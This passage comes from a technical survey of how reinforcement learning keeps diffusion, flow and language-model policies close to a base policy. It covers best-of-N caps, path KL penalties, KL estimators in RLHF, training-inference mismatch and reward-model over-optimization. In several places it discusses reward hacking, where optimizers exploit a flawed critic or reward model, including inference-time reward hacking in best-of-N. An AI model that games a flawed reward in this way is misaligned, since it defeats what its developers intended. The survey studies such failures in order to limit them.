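In one dimension, for example, a velocity of −2.3x shrinks noise with a standard deviation of 1 to actions with a standard deviation of 0.1. The log-density rises by 2.3 nats along the way, so the density increases tenfold. In a real policy, the sum of slopes varies from point to point, and computing it exactly takes roughly one extra pass through the network per action dimension at every step. Estimating it with random projections takes less computation but makes the result noisy.

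The formula also assumes infinitely small time steps, but robots use only a few steps. With ten equal steps, the flow in the example produces actions with a standard deviation of 0.073 instead of 0.1. The formula then understates the log density at the center by 0.31 nats per dimension.

Developers can get exact densities if they design the model for them. *Mean Flow Policy Optimization* (2026) describes GenPO, a method that builds an invertible diffusion model so that the change-of-variables formula applies. *FlowRL* (Gao, Chen and colleagues, 2026) compared many ways of training diffusion policies and found that GenPO needs much more computation to train than an ordinary Gaussian policy. *Diffusion Policy through Conditional Proximal Policy Optimization* (Liu, Yang and Chen, 2026) adds that users of such methods usually keep the number of steps small to save computation.

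### Choosing the best of several actions

The simplest workaround leaves the imitator unchanged. IDQL (2023) trains a diffusion clone on recorded actions and separately trains a critic, a network that estimates the value Q(s,a). In each state it draws N actions from the clone and takes the one with the highest estimated value. This is best-of-N sampling, though robotics papers often call it rejection sampling. It makes no action more than N times as likely as under the clone. *Value Flows* (2025) uses the same selection with a flow clone and describes it as an implicit KL constraint.

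*Flow Q-Learning* (Park, Li and Levine, 2025) tested a flow version of IDQL, a best-of-N method, on 50 simulated tasks in which robots walk through mazes, play soccer or move objects. It averaged 30 out of 100, with scores ranging from 79 for moving a single cube to 3 in the largest maze. A flow policy trained to imitate the recorded actions, with more weight on those the critic rated higher, averaged 16. The two methods also trained their critics differently, so best-of-N selection may not explain the whole gap.

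*DPDP* (An and Zhou, 2026) describes several drawbacks of ranking samples with a critic. Finding a useful action that is rare under the imitator takes many draws, and an action the imitator never produces can't be found. Drawing more candidates also gives more chances to pick one whose value the critic overestimates. A developer who distrusts the critic may want the first two restrictions, since the quantilizer's guarantee depends on them. Overestimation is still a danger, but keeping the number of candidates N small limits it.

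The cap still weakens with each repeated choice. Many robot policies output a chunk of several actions and carry them all out before choosing again. In a 200-step episode, chunks of five reduce the number of choices from 200 to 40. With best-of-8, an entire episode can then become at most 8^40 times likelier, down from 8^200. But 8^40 is about 10^36, so chunking alone gives no useful protection against a harmful sequence.

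Q-chunking combines action chunks with best-of-N selection. According to *OGPO* (Patil, Nakamoto and colleagues, 2026), Q-chunking fine-tunes the policy on the actions that the critic ranks highest. The next round of selection starts from a policy that already differs from the original clone. Even if every fit were perfect, five rounds of best-of-8 could make an action 8^5, or 32,768, times as likely as under the original clone. To keep the cap at a factor of 8, the developer has to keep sampling from the frozen clone.

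### Penalizing the whole denoising path

A penalty on the denoising path avoids the integral, because the density of a path is a product of Gaussians. *Behavior-Regularized Diffusion Policy Optimization for Offline Reinforcement Learning* (Gao, Wu and colleagues, 2025) penalizes the KL divergence between the new policy's distribution over paths and the base policy's. Both policies start from the same noise distribution, so only the denoising steps contribute to the divergence.

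Suppose that at one step the new policy has mean μ1, the base policy has mean μ2, and both have standard deviation σ. The log-ratio at a point x is

(‖x − μ2‖² − ‖x − μ1‖²)/(2σ²).

Let d be the number of action dimensions. Over draws from the new policy, ‖x − μ1‖² averages dσ² and ‖x − μ2‖² averages dσ² + ‖μ1 − μ2‖². Subtracting gives

KL for one step = ‖μ1 − μ2‖²/(2σ²).

To estimate the path KL, the developer runs the new policy, feeds each partly denoised action to both networks, and adds up this quantity over the steps. The noise schedule fixes σ in advance, so σ can't collapse in unfamiliar states the way the learned standard deviations of Rudner and colleagues' clones did, but the base network's mean can still be wrong in those states.

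As with other latent-variable models, the path KL is at least as large as the action KL, because it also includes the average KL divergence between the paths that lead to each action. It can be much larger. For example, one policy might draw noise z with standard deviation 1 and output 0.8z plus fresh noise with standard deviation 0.6, while another draws z the same way and outputs −0.8z plus the same kind of fresh noise. Both produce normally distributed actions with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, so the action KL is zero. But given z, their means differ by 1.6z, so the path KL is 2.56/0.72, or about 3.6 nats.

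In theory, this overestimate doesn't change the optimal policy. KL-regularized optimization over whole paths multiplies the base policy's probability for each path by exp(Q(s,a^0)/β) and normalizes. This multiplier depends only on the final action, so paths to the same action keep their relative probabilities, and their total probability is proportional to π0(a|s)·exp(Q(s,a)/β), as in the usual optimum. In practice the match is approximate, because the new policy's steps must be Gaussian and the ideal steps are exactly Gaussian only in the limit of infinitely many steps.

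BDPO, the algorithm in the 2025 paper, also learns values for partly denoised actions, which lets it improve the policy one denoising step at a time. On nine simulated walking tasks from D4RL, a set of recorded data for robot learning, BDPO averaged 94.7 and IDQL 82.1. A score of 100 roughly matches an expert. On six maze tasks, BDPO averaged 83.7 and IDQL 79.1. When Gao and colleagues replaced BDPO's diffusion policy with a Gaussian one and retuned the penalty, training generally converged faster but often ended at a lower score.

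The rewards in these tasks were the real goal. In *Diffusion Alignment as Variational Expectation-Maximization*, Lee, Kim and colleagues (2025) instead optimized an imperfect reward, a model's aesthetic score for generated images. Their method, DAV, searches for high-reward denoising paths and trains the image generator Stable Diffusion on them. One version adds a KL penalty at each step for moving away from the original generator. They also measured diversity and ImageReward, a separate model's prediction of how much people would like an image for its prompt. Higher is better on all three measures.

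| Model | Aesthetic score (optimized) | Diversity | ImageReward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original generator | 5.40 | 0.65 | 0.90 |
| DAV without KL | 8.04 | 0.53 | 0.95 |
| DAV with KL | 6.99 | 0.58 | 1.13 |
| DDPO | 6.83 | 0.48 | 0.27 |

The penalty lowered the optimized score but improved the other two. This suggests that some of the extra aesthetic score came from over-optimization, although ImageReward is also an imperfect model. The penalty was computed on the paths found by the search, so it doesn't directly measure how far the finished model's own paths moved.

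### Treating denoising steps as actions

DDPO, in the last row of the table, trains the image generator by reinforcement learning and treats each denoising step as an action. DPPO does the same for robots. It uses PPO, which requires the ratio of an action's probability under the updated policy to its probability under the previous one. That ratio is easy to compute for a Gaussian denoising step. *MoDex* (2026), a paper on robot hands that grasp several objects in turn, calls DPPO the primary reinforcement learning method for fine-tuning diffusion policies.

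Using path probabilities introduces no bias when the only goal is to maximize reward. Reward depends only on the final action, so averaging over paths gives the same expected reward, and the same gradient, as averaging over actions. The randomness of the path only makes the gradient estimate noisier.

PPO's limit on policy changes is a poor substitute for a KL penalty because it compares each policy with the previous version. If each update could make an action at most 20 percent more likely, 100 updates could still make it about 83 million times as likely as under the original clone. A developer can fix this by penalizing the path KL from the frozen clone, since both networks output the mean of each denoising step. *MoDex* fine-tunes only the last few denoising steps. The unchanged steps add nothing to the path KL, but the later ones can still change the action substantially.

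The steps of a flow policy have no randomness, so σ is zero and the formula for the KL divergence divides by zero. Developers therefore add Gaussian noise to each step during training. Halving σ quadruples the penalty for the same difference in means, so the measured KL depends partly on the noise level they chose.

DPPO needs a lot of practice in the environment. OGPO, a method from Patil and colleagues, needs less because it uses a critic to score the action at the end of each denoising path. It can generate and score many actions for one recorded state without moving the robot, much as a language model can write several answers to one prompt. They report that OGPO raised poorly trained clones to nearly full success with no expert data in the replay buffer. This is a strong result, but it also means the optimizer can move far from its starting policy. They recommend further measures, including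 extra training on successful episodes, to stop the policy from exploiting the critic's errors.

Liu, Yang and Chen's method needs only samples from the old policy. It draws an action, adds a Gaussian correction whose density is known, and uses PPO to improve the correction. It then fits a new flow model to the corrected actions and repeats the process. The known density covers only the correction, so it doesn't measure how far the fitted model has moved in total from the original imitator.

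### Penalizing the distance between actions

Flow Q-learning replaces the KL penalty with a distance between actions. It first clones the demonstrations with a flow policy, G0(s,z), which turns noise z into an action through many steps. It then trains another network, G(s,z), to produce an action in a single step. For each state and noise vector, training minimizes

−Q(s,G(s,z)) + α‖G(s,z) − G0(s,z)‖².

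Both networks receive the same noise, so the developer can compare their outputs without computing either density. The average squared distance between the outputs is an upper bound on the squared 2-Wasserstein distance, which is the smallest average squared distance that probability has to move to turn one action distribution into the other. The bound holds because pairing actions generated from the same noise is one way of moving the probability.

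Penalizing squared distance loses the cap on probability ratios. Suppose a clone always sets a cup down 2 to 10 centimeters from the edge of a table, with every distance in that range equally likely. The critic wrongly gives higher scores to positions closer to the edge, so the new policy places every cup 3 centimeters closer. One cup in eight now falls off, although the clone never dropped one. The KL divergence is infinite, but the squared distance is only 9 square centimeters.

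The formula shows why this can happen. Setting its derivative to zero gives

G(s,z) = G0(s,z) + ∇Q/(2α),

where ∇Q is the slope of the value at the new action. Each action moves in the direction that the critic prefers, and the base policy's probability for the new action doesn't appear anywhere.

A weaker guarantee remains if hidden costs change smoothly. If moving an action by one unit changes its cost by at most L, the expected cost in a state rises by at most L times the square root of the average squared distance between the new policy's actions and the clone's in that state. With L = 5 and an average squared distance of 0.01, the increase is at most 0.5. The cup example doesn't meet this condition because the cost jumps at the edge. Training also averages the distance over recorded states, so the new policy may differ more from the clone in other states it reaches.

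A clone's false certainty, which ruined some of the Gaussian experiments, does much less damage with the squared distance than with KL. If a clone is far too certain in an unfamiliar state, with a standard deviation of 0.01, moving the mean by 0.5 adds 1,250 nats to the KL divergence but only 0.25 to the squared distance.

On the 50 simulated tasks, Flow Q-learning averaged 44, compared with 30 for best-of-N and 31 for a strong method with Gaussian policies. The most controlled comparison was with a version that used the same code and network sizes but trained the flow policy itself to maximize value, by differentiating through all its steps. That version averaged 29. On the larger of two puzzle tasks, however, Flow Q-learning scored 17, while best-of-N selection scored 25 with the flow clone and 29 with IDQL's diffusion clone. Park and colleagues had to tune α for each environment, which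 is difficult if the available reward is flawed.

According to *A Survey of Flow Matching in Reinforcement Learning* (2026), Flow Q-learning doesn't have to run the flow when the robot acts, because it deploys only the one-step policy. *Value Flows* uses this kind of policy when training in the environment, where adjusting α changes how far the policy can depart from the clone. It uses best-of-N when learning from recorded data.

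### Combining models by adding their scores

A diffusion model doesn't readily provide the density of an action, but it does provide the slope of the log-density, known as the score. The network that removes noise supplies an estimate of this slope at every noise level. Normalizing constants don't affect slopes, so the KL-regularized optimum has the score

∇ log π*(a|s) = ∇ log π0(a|s) + ∇Q(s,a)/β.

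A developer can therefore steer a diffusion clone by adding the critic's slope while it removes noise.

An and Zhou's method, DPDP, applies this idea to complete models. A planner proposes the next state g, and three diffusion models judge the possible actions. One, pI, imitates the recorded actions that led from s to g. Another, pB, is a clone that ignores the plan. The last, pQ, is a policy trained with a critic. DPDP aims to sample from

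p*(a|s,g) ∝ pI(a|s,g) · [pQ(a|s)/pB(a|s)]^(1/β).

This is the KL-regularized optimum with pI as the base policy and log pQ − log pB as the reward. Its score is pI's score plus 1/β times the difference between the scores of pQ and pB, so computing it doesn't require evaluating a density.

Adding the scores is exact for finished actions but usually wrong for noisy ones. Suppose β = 1 and all three models are Gaussians centered on zero, with variance 0.5 for pI and pQ and variance 1 for pB. The target then has variance 1/3, so adding noise with variance 1 should give a variance of 1.33. But adding the same noise to each model and then combining the scores gives a variance of 1.2. Adding the critic's slope directly causes a similar error.

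DPDP reduces the error with Langevin steps, which move the noisy action along the combined score and add a little fresh noise. One step per noise level improved the average return on all three groups of tasks. More steps lowered the return on the AntMaze tasks, in which a four-legged robot crosses a maze. An and Zhou also trained a single diffusion model toward the same target, so that the robot can run one model per action instead of three. The table gives average scores over five random seeds.

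| Tasks | Planner | Critic-trained policy | Added scores | Fine-tuned model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AntMaze (4 mazes) | 81.2 | 81.4 | 82.4 | 85.7 |
| Maze2D (3 mazes) | 159.5 | 158.2 | 168.9 | 167.4 |
| Walking (9 tasks) | 83.4 | 88.8 | 84.5 | 84.3 |

Combining the models helped most in the mazes, where both planning and good individual actions matter. Nearly three quarters of the fine-tuned model's total gain over the planner on AntMaze came from one of the four mazes. An and Zhou also tried drawing several actions from pI and taking the one the critic ranked highest. Both versions of DPDP did better than this on every Maze2D layout.

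DPDP gives no cap relative to the clone or to pI. The ratio between pQ and pB can be arbitrarily large, and the sampler only approximates its target. The developer can't easily check the result because none of the models provides a density.

### Diffusion language models

Diffusion language models raise the same problem for text. An ordinary language model writes from left to right, so one pass over an answer gives the probability of every token. A masked diffusion model starts with every token hidden and reveals them over several rounds. If it reveals one token at a time in random order, the probability of an answer is an average over all possible orders, and a 20-token answer has about 2.4 × 10^18 of them.

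Developers who use reinforcement learning therefore often replace the log-probability with an estimate of the ELBO. To compute it, they hide a random part of the answer, measure how well the model predicts the hidden tokens, weight the result, and average over several random masks.

The ELBO can be biased even with unlimited masks. Suppose an answer has two tokens, and the model gives the whole answer probability 0.4 if it reveals the first token first and 0.1 if it reveals the second token first. The true probability is the average, 0.25, whose logarithm is −1.39. The ELBO averages the logarithms of 0.4 and 0.1, which gives −1.61. The two results would agree if the model assigned the same probability in both orders.

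Revealing several tokens at once causes another mismatch. Suppose a model should answer "ice cream" or "hot soup" with equal probability. If it picks both words at the same time, it chooses each independently and produces "ice soup" a quarter of the time. An ELBO for revealing one word at a time could correctly give "ice soup" a probability of zero, but the developer deploys a different policy, so a KL penalty based on that ELBO would use the wrong base policy.

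Using few masks adds variance, and exponentiating the estimate turns some of that variance into bias. If the estimated log-ratio has Gaussian noise with a standard deviation of 1 nat, the probability ratio is 1.65 times too high on average, and at 2 nats it is 7.4 times too high. Even much smaller errors interfere with PPO, which typically limits ratios to between 0.8 and 1.2. With a standard deviation of 0.5 nats, an answer whose probability hasn't changed would appear outside that range 69 percent of the time.

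Applying the same random masks to both models reduces this noise because their errors partly cancel. An and Zhou's fine-tuning does the equivalent for robot actions. It adds the same noise to an action for the new model and the frozen reference model, and uses the difference in their denoising errors in place of a log-ratio. The models are identical when fine-tuning begins, so the difference is exactly zero in every draw.

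Robot policies also show how ELBO estimates can fail during reinforcement learning. FPO and its successor, FPO++, estimate PPO's ratio as exp(old denoising error − new denoising error). In the *FlowRL* benchmark, FPO++ generally learned reasonably well but occasionally collapsed. Gao and colleagues traced the collapses to actions that did worse than expected, for which the training objective was unbounded. Because the ELBO is a lower bound on an action's log-probability, training can lower it for a bad action by loosening the bound, without making the action less likely. The same can happen with bad answers from a language model, so reducing an upper bound on their probability would be safer.

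A penalty based on the path KL doesn't need ELBOs. In each round, a masked diffusion model gives a probability to every token at each hidden position, so a developer can calculate the KL divergence for the revealed positions exactly. This requires both models to choose positions by the same random rule. If each model instead reveals the tokens it is most confident about, they may choose different positions, which makes the path KL infinite. Lee and colleagues applied DAV to a masked diffusion model of DNA, which works much like a language model with a very small vocabulary.

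### Performance and protection

The *FlowRL* benchmark includes methods from most of these families. Gao and colleagues took the IDQL and IQL scores from previously published results and ran the other three methods themselves. The average scores on the nine D4RL walking tasks were as follows.

| Method | How it uses the critic | Average score |
|---|---|---|
| BDPO | Trains a diffusion policy with a path KL penalty | 95.2 |
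| DAC | Trains a diffusion policy toward the critic's slope | 93.9 |
| Diffusion-QL | Differentiates through the denoising steps, with a cloning loss | 85.9 |
| IDQL | Selects the best of N actions from a clone | 82.1 |
| IQL | Trains a Gaussian policy on weighted actions | 77.0 |

BDPO and *FlowRL* share a first author, but DAC scored close to BDPO. IDQL is the only method in the table with a strict cap on each action, and it scored lowest among the diffusion methods. Its low score doesn't count against the cap as a safety measure, because the reward in these tasks was the real goal. With a flawed reward, some of the other methods' extra optimization could have been harmful.

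Diffusion policies also weren't always worth the extra computation. Gao and colleagues compared DPPO, GenPO and FPO++ with ordinary PPO for reinforcement learning on four robot tasks, using 200 million simulated steps. PPO with a Gaussian policy gave the best and most stable results overall. None of the policies started from a trained imitator, so the comparison provides little evidence about fine-tuning one that already performs well.

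The methods provide very different protection when the critic or the reward is wrong:

| Workaround | Limit on departure from the base policy |
|---|---|
| Best-of-N from a frozen imitator | Each choice makes no action more than N times as likely |
| Path KL penalty | The measured path KL is at least as large as the action KL |
| PPO on denoising steps | Restrains each update, but not the total change unless the developer adds a path KL penalty |
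| Flow Q-learning | Penalizes the average distance between actions, which limits hidden costs only if they change smoothly |
| Adding scores | No cap, and the sampler only approximates its target |
| Difference between two ELBOs | The estimated log-ratio can be too high or too low |

The difference between the first two rows matters most for rare, harmful actions. Suppose the base policy takes such an action one time in a million. If the measured path KL is 1 nat, the new policy could take it 9.5 percent of the time. Best-of-6 has almost the same KL divergence, at most 0.96 nats, but takes the harmful action at most six times in a million.

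## What large systems do in practice

Most large language models can compute the probability of a finished answer in a single pass, so a KL penalty adds little computation to training. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Liu, Shi and Sun, 2026) describes the standard recipe, in which developers first fine-tune a model on human-written answers (behavioral cloning). They then train a reward model on people's choices between pairs of answers, and train the language model to maximize the reward model's score minus a KL penalty for diverging from the fine-tuned model.

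### One-sample estimates of the KL divergence

Nobody can add up the divergence over every possible answer, so developers estimate it from the answers that the new policy writes. Suppose there are two possible actions, the new policy π has probabilities (0.5, 0.5), and the base policy π0 has (0.25, 0.75). The true KL divergence is 0.144 nats. Three estimators are in common use, each computed from one sampled action, with r = π0/π:

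| Estimator | First action drawn | Second action drawn | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| K1: the log-ratio, −log r | 0.693 | −0.405 | 0.144 |
| K2: half the squared log-ratio | 0.240 | 0.082 | 0.161 |
| K3: r − 1 − log r | 0.193 | 0.095 | 0.144 |

K1 is correct on average but varies widely, and it can be negative even though the divergence never is. K3 adds r − 1, whose average under π is zero when π0 gives no probability to actions that π never takes. In this example, adding that term cancels most of the variation. K2 is slightly wrong on average.

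### Which estimator gives the right gradient

Even with a good estimate of the divergence, developers can train the policy in the wrong direction. Tang and Munos (2025), in *On a few pitfalls in KL divergence gradient estimation for RL*, found this mistake in several open-source projects and papers. Changing the policy affects the average penalty by changing both the estimate for each action and how often each action is drawn. Adding the estimator to the training loss and differentiating it captures only the first effect, while subtracting it from the reward as a fixed number captures only the second.

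In the example, let p be the new policy's probability for the first action. At p = 0.5 the true divergence rises with a slope of log 3, or 1.10, so the penalty should push p down with that force. The estimators give these slopes:

| Estimator | Added to the loss | Subtracted from the reward | Both together |
|---|---|---|---|
| K1 | 0 | 1.10 | 1.10 |
| K2 | 1.10 | 0.16 | 1.26 |
| K3 | 1.00 | 0.10 | 1.10 |

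K1 therefore belongs in the reward and K2 in the loss. K1 in the loss has no effect on average and only adds noise. K3 in the reward is worse, because it can push the policy away from the base policy. For example, if p had fallen to 0.05, below the base policy's 0.25, this penalty would push it even lower.

Tang and Munos prove that K3 in the loss follows the gradient of the reversed divergence, KL(π0 ‖ π), though it looks nearly right here. This change is serious for limited optimization. Suppose the base policy takes a harmful action once in a million times and the new policy takes it half the time. The intended divergence is 6.2 nats and the reversed one is 0.69, so at β = 0.1 the penalty drops from 0.62 units of reward to 0.07. For the introduction's three answers with β = 0.005, the bad third answer has probability 0.86 at the optimum under the reversed penalty and 0.69 under the intended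 one. GRPO, a popular algorithm for training language models to reason, uses K3 in the loss.

Shah, Obando-Ceron and colleagues (2025), in *A Comedy of Estimators*, tested K1 and K3 in both the reward and the loss by training a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model and an 8-billion-parameter Llama model on mathematics problems. K3 in the reward led to partial or complete collapse at every penalty strength they tried, and K1 in the loss was often unstable. K1 in the reward and K3 in the loss both trained stably, and K1 in the reward gave the better models. With β = 0.05, its relative advantage over K3 in the loss averaged 6 percent on mathematics and 19 percent on science questions outside the training topic for the Qwen model, and 16 percent and 4 percent for the Llama model. The reward in these experiments was the real goal, a correct final answer, so they don't test protection from a flawed reward.

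In long answers, an early token can lead to a passage where the two models disagree strongly, but a loss computed token by token doesn't penalize the early token for that. Tang and Munos show that such losses give at best part of the gradient for a whole answer. Putting K1 in the reward and assigning every token the total penalty for the answer avoids this problem.

Developers have since adopted several corrections. *Future-KL Regularized GRPO* (2026) combines K3's value with K2's gradient. *Principled RL for Diffusion LLMs Emerges from a Sequence-Level Perspective* (2025) uses K2 for diffusion language models because the ratio in K3 becomes unstable when it covers a whole answer. *DeepSeek-V3.2* (2025), the report on an open-weight Chinese model, describes the best-documented correction in a large system. This correction multiplies K3 by the ratio of the current policy's probability to that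 of the older version that wrote the answer, then differentiates the product. The result includes both effects, which in the example are 1.00 and 0.10 and sum to the correct 1.10. Because the correction applies to each token separately, it still leaves out the effect of early tokens on later ones.

According to the same report, a weak KL penalty, or none, can work better in domains such as mathematics, which makes sense where a rule can check the answer. We therefore can't assume that a language model trained by reinforcement learning stayed close to its base policy. The choice of base policy also matters. DeepSeek first trained specialist models by reinforcement learning, used them to write training data for the final model, and then trained that model by reinforcement learning again. If the penalty in the last stage is measured from the model at the start of that stage, a small divergence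 is little evidence that the final model is close to human-written text.

### Truncated sampling

The probability that a language model assigns to an answer may also differ from the probability that the system produces it. Many systems use top-p sampling, which keeps only the most likely tokens that together reach a set share of the probability, such as 95 percent, and rescales their probabilities to add up to one. If the kept tokens hold exactly 95 percent at every step, each one becomes 1/0.95 times as likely as it was under the model. A 100-token text made entirely of kept tokens becomes 1/0.95^100, or about 169, times as likely. The system cannot produce any text that contains a discarded token.

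A quantilizer caps how much more likely an answer can become relative to the distribution it samples from. Best-of-10 on truncated samples makes no answer more than 10 times as likely as under truncated sampling, but it can make a 100-token answer 1,690 times as likely as under the probabilities the model assigns before truncation. A developer who used those untruncated probabilities to estimate the risk of a harmful answer could get a figure that is far too low. Counting harmful answers among truncated samples would avoid this error.

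Truncation also distorts a KL penalty. If the developer rescales the new policy's probabilities but not the base policy's, an unchanged model appears to have diverged by 5.1 nats after 100 tokens. If the developer removes each policy's unlikely tokens separately, one policy may produce a token that the other cannot produce, which makes the divergence infinite.

DeepSeek's developers kept truncation during training so that the model would not learn from very unlikely tokens. They record which tokens the sampler kept at each step and apply the same restriction to the policy being trained. They report that combining this with top-p sampling kept the model's use of language consistent during training. In *On the Origin and Evolution of Training-Inference Mismatch in LLM Reinforcement Learning*, Li, Zhou and Lan (2026) recommend that the sampler return the probabilities it drew from. They also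 recommend passing the tokens themselves to the training software, since converting text back into tokens can produce a different sequence.

### Disagreement between inference and training software

Even without truncation, a model can have two sets of probabilities. Developers usually generate answers with fast inference software and compute gradients with separate training software. Both load the same weights, but they round numbers differently and add them in different orders, and the small errors build up through the network.

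*Diagnosing Training-Inference Mismatch in LLM Reinforcement Learning via a Zero-Mismatch Reference* (2026) shows the effect on one sentence from an 8-billion-parameter model. The inference software continued "The problem states" with "that", while the training software's most likely continuation was a colon and a line break. The two agreed closely on most tokens. In training runs with a smaller model, the average disagreement was also small, but the largest in a batch could reach about 1 nat.

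To test whether this matters, the researchers built inference software that matches the training software exactly. They used both this and ordinary inference software to train a 30-billion-parameter mixture-of-experts model, which sends each token through a few of its many subnetworks. The training reward rose to 0.574 and then fell to 0.255 with the ordinary software, but reached 0.753 with the matching software. Only the inference software differed between the runs, so this is strong evidence that small numerical errors can ruin training on their own.

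KL estimates can be an unreliable way to monitor training. In one of their tests, with a smaller model, the reward began to fall while the estimated divergence between successive policies stayed nearly flat for 700 steps. The software had computed both sets of probabilities it was comparing, so the estimate left out how they differed from the distribution that had generated the answers.

*Defeating the Training-Inference Mismatch via FP16* (Qi, Liu and colleagues, 2025) attributes the mismatch to the number format. The usual format, BF16, can't represent any number between 1 and 1.0078. FP16 covers a smaller range but has steps eight times finer. Switching to FP16 made the mismatch, measured over whole answers, about 24 times smaller. On 1,460 problems that the starting model could sometimes solve, training with FP16 reached 99 percent accuracy, while the only corrected BF16 method that stayed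 stable reached 95 percent.

Training improves the policy as the training software computes it, but users receive answers from the inference software. Qi and colleagues call this the deployment gap, and correcting the gradient doesn't remove it. The gap also affects a KL penalty, which limits the divergence of the training software's version of the policy rather than the deployed one. In runs that eventually collapsed, Qi and colleagues saw one program give a token a probability near 1 while the other gave it a probability near 0, with identical weights.

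Finer rounding may not be enough for mixture-of-experts models, because a tiny error can send a token to a different subnetwork. Yu, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Training-Inference Mismatch in LLM Reinforcement Learning*, found that this makes large disagreements much more common. The usual remedy is to weight each token by k, the training software's probability for it divided by the inference software's. Yu and colleagues separate this ratio into two parts:

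k = p + (1 − p)·e^ε,

where p is the training software's probability for the token and ε is the difference between the two programs' log-odds. With ε = 2, a token with p = 0.5 gets a weight of 4.2, while a token with p = 0.99 gets only 1.06. A fixed cap on k therefore mostly affects uncertain tokens. They cap ε instead, and this gave the highest average score on five mathematics benchmarks for all three models they tested.

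To address the routing problem, DeepSeek's developers record which subnetworks the inference software used and make the training software use the same ones. They describe this as crucial for stability. They also discard low-scoring answers whose probabilities have changed too much. According to *Diagnosing Training-Inference Mismatch*, DeepSeek-V4, released in 2026, uses faster versions of calculations whose results don't depend on how many requests the computer handles at once.

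Old weights are a second source of disagreement. To save time, large systems often let the sampler keep generating text with old weights while training continues. Li and colleagues tested both sources on a small model that solves arithmetic puzzles. One sampler used low-precision 8-bit numbers, and another kept its initial weights for all 40 training steps. The table shows the percentage of test puzzles solved. Training without either problem raised this from 8.2 to 46.5 percent.

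| Correction | 8-bit sampler | Outdated sampler | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 26.4 | 0.2 | 0.2 |
| Weight tokens by the probability ratio, capped at 2 | 43.2 | 20.9 | 27.1 |
| Subtract the sampler's average gradient | 46.5 | 12.2 | 18.4 |
| Both corrections | 46.0 | 32.0 | 30.5 |

The corrections nearly eliminated the harm from rounding but recovered only part of the loss from outdated weights. Li and colleagues' own method, which also updates the sampler when the ratios become too uneven, did about as well as the last row. These were short runs on a small model, so the effect sizes may not carry over to large systems.

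Best-of-N avoids this problem if the developer samples from the system that users will see. Its cap is then relative to that system's actual output distribution, regardless of the probabilities either program returns.

### Best-of-N with flawed scores

The cap doesn't guarantee good answers when the reward model is flawed. Yu, Wu and Block (2026), in *From Curiosity to Caution*, drew up to 512 answers per question from a 3-billion-parameter language model and returned the one that a reward model scored highest. On grade-school mathematics, accuracy rose to 79.3 percent, then fell to 71.5 percent at 512 answers. On BigBench-Hard, a set of varied reasoning tasks, accuracy fell from a peak of 17.3 percent to 1.7 percent.

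A policy can fail almost completely even when its KL divergence from the base policy is moderate. Best-of-512 has a KL divergence of at most 5.2 nats, but if 0.5 percent of the base policy's answers are wrong ones that the reward model scores above all others, best-of-512 will return one of them 92 percent of the time.

Their remedy lowers the score of unusual answers. They train a small network to predict the reward model's internal features on ordinary answers from the base policy. The network predicts poorly on answers unlike its training data, so they use its error to measure how unusual an answer is and subtract a multiple of that error from the reward. The method doesn't require action probabilities. The table gives accuracy in percent, first at the best N and then at N = 512.

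| Selection by | Grade-school mathematics | Harder mathematics (MATH-500) | BigBench-Hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reward model | 79.3, then 71.5 | 11.5, then 8.5 | 17.3, then 1.7 |
| Reward minus strangeness | 82.6, then 81.1 | 12.3, then 10.1 | 18.5, then 11.0 |
| Lowest strangeness only | 81.3, then 80.3 | 13.6, then 11.9 | 22.9, then 22.1 |

On the last two sets, ignoring the reward altogether worked best. The strangeness network was trained only on grade-school mathematics, so it transferred surprisingly well, but the result also suggests that this reward model was a poor guide to those tasks. In a separate comparison on grade-school mathematics, raising the penalty's weight from 0.2 to 0.8 increased accuracy at N = 512 from 72.5 to 81.0 percent. A developer without correct answers to test against would have had trouble choosing between the two weights.

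Yu, Wu and Block consider the χ² method of Huang and colleagues too conservative in practice, because it treats all unusual answers alike, even the unusually good ones. This caution may be an advantage for a developer worried about rare disasters, but none of these tests measured rare harm.

Another approach is to choose the N that gives the highest average true reward. *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* (Khalaf, Mayrink Verdun et al., 2025) proves that the average true reward of best-of-N has at most one turning point as N grows. It may rise throughout, fall throughout, rise and then fall, or fall and then rise, so the theorem's title, which calls reward hacking inevitable, overstates the result. A single turning point makes the best N easy to search for, but the paper's search method requires examples with known true rewards.

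They also propose best-of-Poisson, which takes a random number from a Poisson distribution with mean μ, adds one, draws that many answers and returns the best. For rewards spread evenly between 0 and 1, its KL divergence is within 0.007 nats of the lowest possible for the same average reward. No answer can become more than μ + 1 times as likely, because the average number of draws is μ + 1. A developer can make any rewards evenly spread by replacing them with ranks, but this discards information about how much better one answer is than another.

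### Anchors to human play and driving

Other systems use a KL penalty because they have to work with people. In the board game Diplomacy, seven players negotiate and then reveal their moves simultaneously. An agent that learns only by playing against copies of itself can settle on conventions that human players don't share.

*Modeling Strong and Human-Like Gameplay with KL-Regularized Search* (Jacob, Wu et al., 2022) introduced piKL, which starts with a policy cloned from records of human games. During play, the agent repeatedly estimates the value of each candidate move against the other players' predicted moves, and updates every player's policy to the KL-regularized optimum, with the clone as the base policy. Because the agent updates the other players' policies too, it predicts that they will play sensibly but still like people. In Diplomacy without negotiation, piKL predicted human moves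 about as well as the clone did and played much better.

Meta's Cicero, published in 2022, used piKL to plan its moves in the full game of Diplomacy, with a clone that also took the conversation into account. A turn can have too many possible moves to consider them all, so the planner considered only a short list of likely ones from the clone. A separate language model wrote messages to fit the plan, and filters removed many of the bad ones. In 40 online games against people, Cicero's average score was 25.8 percent, compared with 12.4 percent for its opponents, and it ranked in the top 10 percent of those who played more than once. This shows that anchoring an agent to human play can help it cooperate and compete with people, though here too the goal was a high score.

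*SPACeR* (2025) applies the idea to simulated traffic. Its base policy is a large model of human driving that chooses from a finite set of short movements, much as a language model chooses tokens, so it gives an explicit probability for each one. Small driving policies then train together in simulation, with a KL penalty toward the large model and a reward for movements to which it assigns high probability. On a Waymo benchmark for realistic traffic, the small policies were competitive with imitation models while being up to 10 times faster and 50 times smaller. The large model is needed only in training, so using explicit probabilities is practical even when the base policy is slow.

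### Robot models that avoid likelihoods

In November 2025, Physical Intelligence introduced π*0.6, a successor to its robot model pi-0.5. π*0.6 produces continuous movements by flow matching. The developers say they avoided standard policy-gradient training because it needs the log-likelihood of an action, which flow-matching models don't readily provide. They also wanted a method that could learn from old data of mixed quality, including demonstrations, the robot's own attempts and corrections by human operators.

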